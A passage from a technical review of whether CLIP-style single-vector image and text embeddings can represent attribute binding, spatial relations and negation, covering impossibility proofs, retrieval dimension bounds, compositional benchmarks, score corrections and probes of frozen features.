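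The encoder can keep the binding if it multiplies each colour vector by its shape vector, coordinate by coordinate, before adding. The red cube becomes $(1,-1,1)$ and the blue sphere $(1,1,-1)$, which add up to $(2,0,0)$. The blue cube and the red sphere add up to $(-2,0,0)$. Both encoders add vectors of three numbers, but only the first loses the binding, because it adds single properties rather than colour-shape pairs.

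### The argument that no ideal CLIP exists

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that every space like CLIP's must behave like the first encoder. They imagine an oracle that can place each image and each text anywhere on the unit sphere, which rules out poor training as the cause of a failure. They list four conditions that an ideal space should meet. The main requirements, given below, use $\mathbf{i}$ for image embeddings, $\mathbf{t}$ for text embeddings, $x,y,z$ for objects and $a,b$ for attributes.

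| Condition | In words | As inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An image is closer to the names of objects in it than to those of absent objects, and a change of attribute matters less than a change of object | $\mathbf{i}(x,y)\cdot\mathbf{t}(z)<\mathbf{i}(x,y)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x)$; $\;\mathbf{i}(x_a)\cdot\mathbf{i}(y)<\mathbf{i}(x_a)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x_b)$ |
| Binding | Images with an attribute are closer to its name, and swapping attributes between objects moves the embedding | $\mathbf{i}(x_b)\cdot\mathbf{t}(a)<\mathbf{i}(x_a)\cdot\mathbf{t}(a)$; $\;\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x_b,y_a)<1$ |
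| Spatial relations | Images that share an arrangement $g_1$ are closer than images that do not | $\mathbf{i}(x,g_2,z)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x,g_1,y)<\mathbf{i}(x,g_1,z)\cdot\mathbf{i}(x,g_1,y)$ |
| Negation | "Not $x$" is far from $x$, and two negated phrases are closer than the phrases they negate | $\mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)>\mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x)$; $\;\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y)>\mathbf{t}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$ |

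The abstract claims that no such space can meet any two of the four conditions together. The proofs are meant to show only that a space meeting the content condition cannot meet any of the other three.

Everything rests on a lemma about images with two objects. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ that is as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all others, which means maximising

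$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\Big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)-\sum_{z\neq x,y}\mathbf{i}(z)\Big)=\mathbf{u}\cdot\big(2\,\mathbf{i}(x)+2\,\mathbf{i}(y)-S\big),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the vectors of all $M$ objects. They take $S$ to be about zero. The best $\mathbf{u}$ then points along $\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)$, so the embedding of the pair is a superposition of the two single embeddings.

The second lemma adds attributes. Because a red car should stay close to other cars, Kang and colleagues write its embedding as $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)$, a slightly shortened car vector plus some of the vector for "red". For objects that "red" suits equally well, such as a car and a ball, the weight $p$ is the same. Superposing the two coloured objects gives

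$$\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b)\;\propto\;\mathbf{i}(x_b,y_a).$$

The two pairings share a single vector, which breaks the binding condition. Kang and colleagues conclude that no retraining, fine-tuning or new scoring rule could fix the embeddings. Their solution is to keep the separate vectors for image patches and words.

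### What happens when the steps are relaxed

The assumption about $S$ is doubtful. The sum of $M$ random unit vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{M}$, which is 22 for 500 objects, while $2\,\mathbf{i}(x)+2\,\mathbf{i}(y)$ has a length of about 2.8. If the 500 vectors are all at right angles to each other, the true maximum has a cosine of 0.06 with the superposition. CLIP's real embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so their sum is even longer. But binding still fails without this assumption, because the maximum then lies along $2\,\mathbf{i}(x)+2\,\mathbf{i}(y)-S$, which doesn't change when the colours are swapped.

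The proof depends on the maximisation step, which the conditions do not require. The content condition is an inequality that requires present objects to score higher than absent ones. Each image therefore has a region of acceptable positions, and two pairings can occupy different points in it.

The following construction satisfies every content and binding inequality in the table. Each object and each colour has its own direction, as does a spare component $h$, and all these directions are at right angles. (512 dimensions have room for 400 objects and 100 colours.) The embedding of a red cube is $\text{cube}+0.5\,\text{red}$, rescaled to length 1. The embedding of two objects is the sum of both objects and half of each colour, plus $0.3h$ for one pairing of colours with objects or minus $0.3h$ for the other, also rescaled to length 1. An image of a cube and a sphere then has a cosine of 0.62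 with "cube" and with "sphere", and 0 with any absent object. If each caption has the same vector as its image, the right caption scores 1 and the one with swapped colours scores 0.93, which is the cosine between the two pairings.

Kang and colleagues consider that attributes might add something other than a fixed vector. They simulated random noise in that term and found that the cosine between the two pairings stayed at about 1. But the condition only requires a cosine below 1, so a value of about 1 does not violate it.

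*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a general theorem. With $N$ dimensions and at least $N+2$ objects, a placement can rank all present objects above all absent ones, in every scene of up to $k$ objects, exactly when $k\le N/2$. For such $k$, some of these placements also score every image higher with its own caption than with any other, including swapped captions. For $N=512$, the limit is 256 objects in one scene.

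The impossibility result comes from Radon's theorem, by which any $N+2$ points in $N$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. For example, when four objects lie on a circle, the segment joining one opposite pair crosses the segment joining the other, so no straight line separates the two pairs.

Lo's axioms do not cover spatial relations or negation, but the proofs that do have the same weakness. The spatial proof uses three images, where the second shares a location with the first and the third shares a relation with it. Of three captions, all fit the first image, two fit the second, and the remaining one fits the third. Maximisation pushes the second and third images in exactly opposite directions, so the first cannot be close to both. This conflict disappears if correct matches only have to score higher than wrong ones. In a plane, put the first image at 0°,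 the second image and its two captions at 60°, and the third image and its caption at −60°. Every correct match has a cosine of at least 0.5 and every wrong one has −0.5, while the first image has a cosine of 0.5 with both of the others.

For negation, Kang and colleagues maximise again and get $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)=-\mathbf{i}(x)$. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then exactly as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures fit both negated phrases. Adding a shared direction $u$ to every negated phrase avoids this. Suppose "not a chair" is $-\text{chair}+u$ and every image contains a little of $u$, so a picture of a penguin is $\text{penguin}+0.5u$. "Not a chair" then has a cosine of 0.32 with the penguin picture, −0.32 with a chair picture, and 0.5 with "not a penguin".

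Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, give a separate argument that no single vector can represent a negation. Suppose some vector scores all cat pictures at most $\beta$ and all others at least $\beta+\delta$. By summing the embeddings of many unrelated pictures, they show that $\beta+\delta$ cannot be positive. They take this to contradict $\delta>0$, but it does so only if $\beta$ is not negative. The exact opposite of the cat vector scores cats about −1 and unrelated pictures about 0, which is consistent with the bound. Their own method scores "A but not N" with a single vector built from the embeddings of A and N, and it retrieves better than the usual embedding of the whole caption.

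### What remains of the binding theorem

A conditional theorem still holds: if a text encoder's output depends only on which words a caption contains, then a caption and its swapped version have the same embedding, and no image encoder can help tell them apart. Lo proves this in three lines and considers it the core of the claim that CLIP cannot bind.

Real encoders do not meet that condition exactly. Across 18 text encoders, Lo measured an average distance of 0.20 to 0.32 between captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and their swapped versions, where identical embeddings would give 0. The result that rules out new scoring rules requires the two vectors to be identical, so it does not carry over to these models. Probes can also recover some binding from CLIP's image vectors, which supports the same conclusion.

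A single vector still has little room for binding. Lo analyses encoders that multiply random colour and object vectors of ±1s and then add the products, as in the second toy encoder. With $k$ objects in the scene, the right caption scores about $2/k$ higher than the swapped one. Simulations in 4,096 dimensions gave margins of 0.9995, 0.4999 and 0.2493 for two, four and eight objects. If the description is nested, with $b$ parts at each of $D$ levels, the ideal margin is $2b^{-D}$, so with two parts per level, each further level halves it.

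Training also gives encoders little reason to use the room they have. In a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image, let $\pi$ be the rate at which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the right one, and $\pi'$ the rate at which a random caption happens to contain the same words. Lo proves that ignoring the pairing costs a model at most

$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2$$

in loss, plus a term that is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 100,000 is a rearrangement of the right one, the first term is 0.000007. A model can therefore come very close to the best possible loss while treating captions as bags of words. This explains the failures better than geometry does, and it suggests that they depend on the training data.

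### Which sets of images one vector can pick out

Text matching ranks stored vectors by their similarity to a phrase's vector, much as a search engine ranks documents against a query. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many dimensions this takes. In one dimension, the documents lie on a line and a query can rank them only from left to right or from right to left, so a document in the middle can never rank first.

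Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus where the document is relevant to the query and a minus where it is not. Suppose each row and each column is assigned a vector, and the dot product of every row vector with every column vector must have the sign in the table. The sign rank is the smallest number of coordinates for which such vectors exist. Weller and colleagues prove that the dimension needed to rank all relevant documents above all others is either the sign rank or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for every fixed dimension there are sets of documents that no query can return.

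To find out when this becomes a problem, they dropped the encoders and optimised the vectors directly, requiring every possible pair of documents to be the top two for some query. They added documents until the optimisation failed. A cubic curve fitted to the points of failure puts the limit at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

These figures are weaker evidence about geometry than they seem. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites older results showing that the sign rank for all sets of $k$ documents is $2k+1$ whenever there are more than $3k$ documents. Five dimensions are therefore enough for every pair among a million documents, whereas the fitted curve implies that five dimensions fail at about 11 documents.

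The difference lies partly in precision. The five-dimensional solution may separate relevant from irrelevant documents by a margin far too small to survive any noise. For a margin $m$, a bound that Bangachev and colleagues credit to Weller's group requires

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)},$$

which comes to 12 dimensions for all pairs among a million documents at $m=0.1$. Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible margin, about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, and that this many also suffice. The choice of loss matters too. In their own experiments, SigLIP's sigmoid loss found working vectors in much smaller dimensions than the loss used for CLIP and in the experiment by Weller and colleagues.

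A concept usually applies to thousands of images rather than two, and a 512-dimensional embedding cannot pick out every set of a thousand images. But nearly all sets of that size are arbitrary collections that no label would refer to. The bound proves that some sets cannot be picked out, but it doesn't show whether any of them is a concept someone might intend.

The limit on what a single embedding can express seems to matter rarely in ordinary search tasks. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query in 20 datasets, computed a vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. Fine-tuned encoders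 mostly memorised their training queries. On one group of reasoning-heavy tasks, two models averaged 96% and 98% on the training queries but 15% and 25% on new ones.

The 95% is a loose upper bound, because the search for each vector used the right answers, and in 768 dimensions it is easy to separate a handful of documents from the rest even if they have nothing in common. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task that a small neural network could solve perfectly. Any learner that uses only aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many of those statistics to do better than chance on this task.

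### Which limits apply to which lists

Only the error floor concerns the information in the vector, so it applies to every list whose candidates are checked against the same embeddings. If binding collapsed completely, that would also concern the information in the vector. In the first toy encoder, SpLiCE could not distinguish "red cube" plus "blue sphere" from "blue cube" plus "red sphere", because both pairs add up to the same vector.

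The sign-rank bound applies to dot products, so it constrains linear heads as well as text matching. An embedding can contain information that a linear head cannot extract. For example, let one feature be $+1$ if the left object is red and $-1$ if it is blue, and let a second feature do the same for the right object. These two features determine whether both objects have the same colour, but a linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A head with one hidden layer can classify all four.

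Text matching is also limited to the vectors that the text encoder produces, whereas a linear head can use any direction, like the query vectors that Wikum and colleagues computed directly. For example, reversing the signs of a head for "chair" gives a head for "no chair", even if the text encoder places that phrase badly. A failure of negation in CLIP's text encoder is therefore a blind spot for a list of phrases scored by CLIP, but not for a list of heads.

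These limits matter for a language model's list only when someone scores the suggestions. The model does use a similar geometry to choose words, because its output layer typically scores each possible next word by a dot product. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) applies Radon's theorem and the same threshold of half the dimension to this case. With 4,096 dimensions, a suitable arrangement of word vectors would allow any set of up to 2,048 words to take the top places. Trained word vectors may not be arranged this well, but with a limit this high, dimension alone is unlikely to keep a concept off the list.

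## Tests with matched pairs of images and captions

A single vector can encode some binding between attributes and objects, but only experiments can show whether trained encoders do this. Researchers usually take two pictures that differ in one respect, such as a red tin beside a blue bottle and a blue tin beside a red bottle, caption each, and check whether the model matches captions to pictures correctly. An encoder that treats captions as bags of words fails this test because both captions contain the same words. Other pairs differ in a single colour, the number of objects, a spatial relation or a negation.

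A dual encoder gives four similarity scores for two images and two captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. Most researchers use three measures from Winoground, a 2022 dataset of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions.

| Score | A pair passes if | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other | $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$ | 25% |
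| Image | each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other | $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$ | 25% |
| Group | it passes both Text and Image | all four | 16.7% |

The chance level for Group is one in six. As Delisle and Perona explain in *CompoSET* (2026), a pair passes Group when the two correct matches have the two highest of the four scores. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings. Multiplying the chance levels for Text and Image, a quarter each, would give the wrong answer because both use the same four scores.

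It helps to split the four scores into parts:

$$\begin{aligned}s_{11}&=\mu+a+c+m, & s_{12}&=\mu+a-c-m,\\ s_{21}&=\mu-a+c-m, & s_{22}&=\mu-a-c+m.\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ is large if image 1 scores high with both captions, $c$ is large if caption 1 scores high with both images, and $m$ measures the match. Subtracting the scores shows that a pair passes Text if $m>|c|$, Image if $m>|a|$, and Group if $m$ exceeds both $|a|$ and $|c|$. The chance level of 16.7% assumes that all three parts tend to be equally large. If an encoder gives some captions or images a high score regardless of what they are paired with, its Group score can fall close to zero even when $m$ is positive for most pairs.

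A model that ignores the images has $a=m=0$ and cannot pass any of the three. But many tests have only one image, with a right and a wrong caption. A model passes such a test if $c+m>0$, so it can pass just because it prefers the right caption regardless of the image.

### Wrong captions that text alone gives away

Much of the early evidence about CLIP came from tests that pair a single image with a right caption and one or more wrong ones. ARO, from 2023, has more than 58,000 items. Many of its wrong captions rearrange the words of the right one, so "The boy is playing in the park" becomes "The park is playing in the boy", which anyone can reject without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) compared 17 CLIP models with two text-only models on ARO and two similar benchmarks, and the text-only models did better on nearly every task.

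SugarCrepe was also proposed as the fix. Its wrong captions are fluent because a language model writes them, and text-only models then filter out pairs that are still too easy. In Lo's formal scheme, the seven subsets come from three operations: replacing an object, attribute or relation; adding an object or attribute; and swapping two objects or attributes.

SugarCrepe's filtering removed only the clues that the filtering models relied on, so other models can still often choose the right caption without seeing the image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 benchmarks and tested several of them with models that could not see the images. One was an image-captioning model that got only the two captions and chose the more probable one. On SugarCrepe it averaged 79.0%, or 82.4% after further training on COCO, the photo collection from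 which SugarCrepe takes its images. CLIP, which sees the images, averaged 72.9%. An ordinary language model from a different family than the filtering models scored 79.5%.

Length is the main clue to the wrong caption in the "add" subsets, because adding a phrase makes that caption longer. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, scored about 99% on them by always choosing the shorter caption. In *BindCLIP* (2026), a scoring method that seemed to beat CLIP on these subsets had no advantage when the two captions were the same length.

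These shortcuts cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones. On swapped attributes, CLIP got 64.0% right and the blind captioning model got 77.6%. CLIP's text encoder may give natural sentences slightly higher scores, so even 64.0% could overstate how well CLIP binds attributes to objects. The shortcuts work less well when SugarCrepe replaces one object with another. The same blind model got only 58.5% right on those pairs and CLIP got 90.9%, so CLIP clearly represents which objects are present.

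Researchers have tried to teach binding by training models on deliberately wrong captions, called hard negatives. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested models on captions reworded without changing their meaning. Adding these captions to the test lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9% and that of models trained on hard negatives by up to 38.7%, while people scored 99%. Apparently the models trained on hard negatives had partly learned to give lower scores to any caption that looks edited. In a list of candidate concepts, two wordings of the same candidate could therefore get quite different scores.

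In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) trained CLIP without hard negatives. They hid the words or image regions that express attributes and relations and trained the model to reconstruct them from the other modality. Accuracy on ARO's word-order task rose from 54.1% to 76.0%, where chance is 20%. On What's Up, a benchmark of spatial relations, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 43.2%, where chance is 41.7%.

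A model can't easily do well on What's Up from the wording of the captions alone, because each preposition is right for some pictures and wrong for others. CLIP mostly chose "left of" whatever the picture showed. Delisle and Perona found that it chose the right caption for 90.7% of pictures with one object to the left of another, and for 11.2% of those with the object to the right. This preference didn't help it overall. Averaged over all prepositions, its accuracy was 51.2%, about what guessing would give, and its Group score was 1.2%.

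The standard benchmark for negation is NegBench, which uses negated captions in retrieval and multiple-choice tasks. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) summarises the original result as near-chance performance with a strong affirmation bias, meaning that models tend to treat negated captions like affirmative ones. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Bi-MCQ* attributes the problem more to structural limitations than to a shortage of data, while *Not Just What's There* (2026) points out that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions.

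*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoder contains a direction for negation, and that shifting representations along it makes the model respond to negated phrases without retraining. This result is hard to reconcile with a purely structural limit. The direction also resembles the shared direction for negated phrases that avoids the problem in theory. The paper also finds serious flaws in the usual negation metrics, so exact scores are weak evidence.

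### One edit at a time

One weakness of Winoground is that its images came from separate searches of a photo library, so the two pictures in a pair usually differ in setting, layout and style as well as in the relation that the captions describe. CompoSET, which Delisle and Perona released in October 2026, removes most of these differences. They used a captioning model and an image generator to create 80 natural-looking scenes, averaging about 20 objects each, and then to edit one thing at a time. One of the researchers checked every picture and discarded 22.4% of the attempted edits. That left 1,776 edits of 16 types, about 22 per scene, each with captions at three lengths.

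An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average, while the two images of a Winoground pair differ in about 97%. In a check of 300 pairs, only two had an unintended change. CLIP's embeddings of a scene and its edited version are also very close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes.

None of the 22 dual encoders reached the 16.7% Group score expected by chance. The best, a large SigLIP 2 model, scored 13.9% (95% interval 12.4% to 15.5%), although it scores 84.3% on SugarCrepe. The smallest OpenAI CLIP model scored 4.4%. Results vary greatly by type of edit, as these Group scores for 14 of the encoders show.

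| Edit | Smallest OpenAI CLIP | Best SigLIP 2 | Highest of 14 encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one colour | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Swap two colours | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Change one material | 1.7% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Swap two materials | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Change an action | 7.9% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Change a state, such as full to empty | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Change the number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
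| Change whether an object is present | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Change an object's position | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Swap the positions of two objects | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Comparing single changes with swaps is the most informative part. When a red tin turns blue, an encoder only has to detect that the picture now contains blue. When the tin and the bottle exchange colours, both colours stay in the picture and in the captions, and the only difference is which object has which colour. All 22 encoders did better on single changes than on swaps, for both colours and materials. The edits that remove an object also test negation, because the longer captions use phrases like "but no glass bottle of water".

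Colour-swap scores far below 16.7% do not establish that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, although Delisle and Perona interpret them that way. If $m$ is close to zero and $c$ is not, both images score higher with the same caption and the pair fails, even though neither assignment has an advantage. CLIP's tendency to choose "left of" is an example. A systematic preference for the wrong assignment would make $m$ negative in well over half of the pairs, and Group scores do not show how often $m$ is negative.

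Their conclusion that hard-negative training does not help also needs a small correction. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with swapped phrases, scored 7.0%, and they compare it with a different CLIP model that scored 7.8%. The OpenAI model of the same size as NegCLIP scored 4.4%, so the training may have helped a little. But most of the gain is outside binding. On swapped colours, NegCLIP scored 3.2% and the OpenAI model 2.2%.

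Richer captions seem to help more. The 52.4% and 18.6% in the colour rows are both from DreamLIP, an encoder trained on long image descriptions written by a multimodal language model. It was the only encoder to exceed 5.8% on swapped colours. This fits the view that binding fails mainly because training on ordinary captions does little to encourage it. But DreamLIP still scored 0.0% on changed positions.

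A model can fail on a long caption for reasons other than binding. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, took captions with $N$ parts and made $N$ wrong versions of each, changing one part at a time. They also wrote a short caption for every part, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and made the same change there, such as "sofa" to "chair". A model passes the long test if it ranks the right caption above all $N$ wrong ones, and the short test if it gets all $N$ short pairs right. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much worse the model does when it has to handle the parts jointly.

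Across 87,000 pairs, this effect explained only part of the decline. Recognition of objects got worse mainly as the number of objects grew, and recognition of attributes as the number of attributes grew. Splitting a complicated candidate concept into simple questions should therefore help, but only partly. In CompoSET, too, the best SigLIP 2 model did only slightly better with short captions (14.6%) than with long ones (12.4%).

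CompoSET's images are synthetic, its captions are in English, and it leaves out age, gender, emotion, lighting and weather. Lighting and weather would matter for the tank pictures. It also doesn't yield a neat list of concepts that encoders lack, because the same type of edit is often easy in one scene and hard in another.

### How much of the failure lies in the scoring rule

A pair can fail Group because of $a$ alone. One image may lie closer than the other to everything that the two captions have in common, such as the mention of a tin and a bottle, and so score higher with both. Anudeep and Poddar devised a correction in November 2026 that removes this effect without retraining the encoder. They call it mean-erasure. For two caption embeddings $C_1$ and $C_2$ of length 1, let

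$$\bar C=\tfrac12(C_1+C_2),\qquad \Delta=\tfrac12(C_1-C_2).$$

These two vectors are at right angles, because $\bar C\cdot\Delta=\frac14(\|C_1\|^2-\|C_2\|^2)=0$. The correction subtracts from each image embedding $I$ its component along $\bar C$, leaving a vector $I'$ with

$$I'\cdot C_1=I\cdot\Delta,\qquad I'\cdot C_2=-I\cdot\Delta.$$

After the correction, each image still scores higher with the same caption as before, so the Text score stays the same. If a pair passes Text, $I\cdot\Delta$ is positive for image 1 and negative for image 2. Caption 1 then scores positive with image 1 and negative with image 2, and caption 2 does the reverse, so the pair also passes Image. Rescaling the corrected image vectors to length 1 doesn't change any of these signs. The Group score therefore equals the original Text score.

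On Winoground, this raised the Group score of a small CLIP model from 9% to 31%. Four other encoders gained 21 to 27 percentage points. On ColorSwap, a test of swapped colours, the gains were 24 to 33 points. The CLIP model had failed on the Image score for 355 Winoground pairs, but 213 of them already had a positive $m$. So a large part of what looked like missing knowledge came from comparing raw scores across different images.

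But the correction also makes the test easier. Since Group now equals Text, random scores would pass 25% of the time instead of 16.7%, so 31% is not far above chance. The remaining 69% of pairs fail because at least one image scores higher with the wrong caption. One of these pairs differs in the numbers of skiers and snowboarders, and another in who is kissing whom.

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) relaxes the rule further. Under its GroupMatch score, a model passes whenever the correct assignment has a higher total than the swapped one ($m>0$). This raised a SigLIP model's Winoground score from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%. But random scores would pass half the time. The rule also assumes that each image has exactly one of the two captions, so GPT-4.1's result is not really comparable with the human estimate of 85.5%, which uses the stricter Group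 score.

The effect of mean-erasure on CompoSET can be calculated from the published scores. The highest Text score of any encoder is 24.5%, so the correction could not raise Group above that. Exchanging the roles of images and captions makes Group equal to the Image score instead, which is at most 29.6%. Both limits are close to the 25% that random scores would get. When the two pictures are nearly identical, a better scoring rule can recover little.

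Mean-erasure needs the actual pair of captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the average of an unrelated pair instead, CLIP's Group score on Winoground fell from 9% to 7.0%, and a prompt made from the caption's nouns gave 7.25%. They also tried corrections that were the same for every pair, which raised the score by at most 0.75 points. Estimating the direction from two captions that CLIP retrieved for each image raised the score to 14.5%, but using 16 or more lowered it to below 9%.

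For an ambiguous label, the correction can therefore help choose between hypotheses that someone has already named, but it cannot find an unnamed one. If a list contains both "tank" and "bright day", a researcher can rank pictures by the difference between their scores for the two phrases, which cancels whatever raises both scores together. If the list contains only "bright day", the researcher doesn't know which other phrase's score to subtract.

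### Generative models

Models that read an image and a caption together do better. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that even a fairly small encoder of this type beats chance on Winoground. Anudeep and Poddar gave the same CLIP features to LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal language model, as separate patches instead of a single vector. LLaVA-1.5 had a Text score of 46.75%, compared with 28.25% for CLIP, so it corrected some caption choices that no change to the scoring rule could have fixed.

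On a sample of 200 CompoSET edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a Group score of 42.5%, about three times that of the best dual encoder. For each edit, it made four separate choices, each between two captions or two images. Delisle and Perona asked every question twice with the options reversed, because the order of the options strongly affected the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second.

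Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%, which is probably somewhat better than guessing. A model that guessed on four separate choices would get all four right 6.25% of the time. The higher chance level of 16.7% applies when the choices are all based on the same four scores. Sonnet was much better at choosing captions (71.5%) than images (47.0%).

Newer models answer most questions about simple relations correctly. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), a November paper with 500 questions about recorded scenes, GPT-6 Astra answered 92.8% of those about relative position correctly, up from 77.1% for GPT-4o, but only 27.4% of those about distance and 71.8% overall. *SpatialChain* (2026) found lower accuracy for Claude 4.6 on left and right, at 76% and 83%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports 80% for GPT-5.4 on counting. Models still struggle with harder spatial tasks. The best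 model in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) scored 58.0%, 29.2 points below people.

Overall scores like these do not show which concept a model used to answer. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) separated a relation in the three-dimensional scene from its appearance in the flat picture, two concepts that usually go together. One statement might be that a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. The obvious cue is whether the cube looks narrower than the gap, but a cube close to the camera looks wider than it is. Dan rendered scenes for five relations, with the cue right for exactly half of the statements.

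At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got 76% to 86% right. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points higher when the cue was right than when it was wrong. Two of the relations, "between" and "touching", were harder for other reasons when the cue was wrong, and without them the gap was 7 to 29 points. On one set of "fits" scenes with a misleading cue, GPT-5.5 got 33% right, which is worse than guessing, and 57% with high reasoning effort.

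The same models got 99% to 100% right when Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and the definitions of the relations. So they could apply the concepts but often failed to recover the layout from the picture. In hypothesis enumeration, such a model can name both candidate meanings of a label and still entangle them. For example, if a label means "the cube fits", GPT-5.5's answers may instead support "the cube looks narrow enough". Ordinary images would rarely reveal the mistake, because in randomly arranged scenes the cues for four of the five relations agreed with the truth in 82% to 99% of cases.

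### From choosing between captions to listing them

Someone choosing between two candidate concepts usually has many labelled images, so an encoder that is only slightly better than guessing may be good enough. For the small CLIP model, $m$ was positive for 64.5% of Winoground pairs. If a particular contrast had that success rate and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 93% of the time with 25 pairs of images and more than 99% of the time with 101 pairs.

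However, the Winoground pairs test 400 different contrasts. CLIP's average score may combine contrasts it nearly always gets right with others it nearly always gets wrong, and for the latter, more images would only make it more likely to choose the wrong candidate. What's Up is more useful here because it repeats the same contrast over many pictures. Given a caption and two pictures, CLIP chose the correct picture 49.8% of the time when the caption said "left of" and 51.7% when it said "right of". These scores are so close to chance that adding pictures would hardly help CLIP tell whether a label meant left or right.

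All of these tests supply both captions, so they measure how well a model distinguishes between given alternatives, not coverage or the probability $q$ that a proposer names the intended concept. A model that recognises swapped colours when it sees both captions may still list only objects and single colours when asked what a label might mean.

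## Probes of what frozen features contain

When CLIP scores the wrong one of two captions higher, its image vector may still contain the information needed to pick the right one. An image with vector $v$ scores higher with caption 1 than with caption 2 if $v\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the captions' vectors. This comparison uses only the direction $t_1-t_2$, which comes from the text encoder. A linear probe can use any direction, so it may distinguish images that the caption scores don't.

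### Colour and shape in scenes with two objects

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran both tests on computer-generated scenes of two objects. The CLEVR dataset shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE show animals in unnatural colours or textures. In the caption test, CLIP chose between a correct caption, such as "yellow sphere and red cube", and the same caption with the colours swapped. For the probes, they trained one linear classifier per object on CLIP's image vectors to predict, for example, the cube's colour.

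| Dataset | CLIP's choice of caption | Probe that knows both colours but not which object has which | Probe on CLIP's image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | about 0.56 | 0.96 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The middle column is a simple calculation that assumes the features behave like a bag of words. Such features would reveal both colours but not which object has which, so a probe would have to guess between two colours instead of eight. On CLEVR, the two objects sometimes have the same colour, which makes guessing a little easier. The real probes did far better than this, and probes on CLIP's text vectors did better still, at 0.99 to 1.00.

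The PUG:SPAR score is the least convincing, because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured. A probe could get the answer from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, and the probes still reached 0.95.

The test scenes paired objects in new ways, but each coloured object had already appeared in training. For example, a probe might be trained on a brown cube beside a blue sphere, then tested on a brown cube beside a red cylinder. The experiment shows that CLIP's image vector records which familiar coloured objects are in a scene, but it doesn't show a general ability to combine any colour with any shape.

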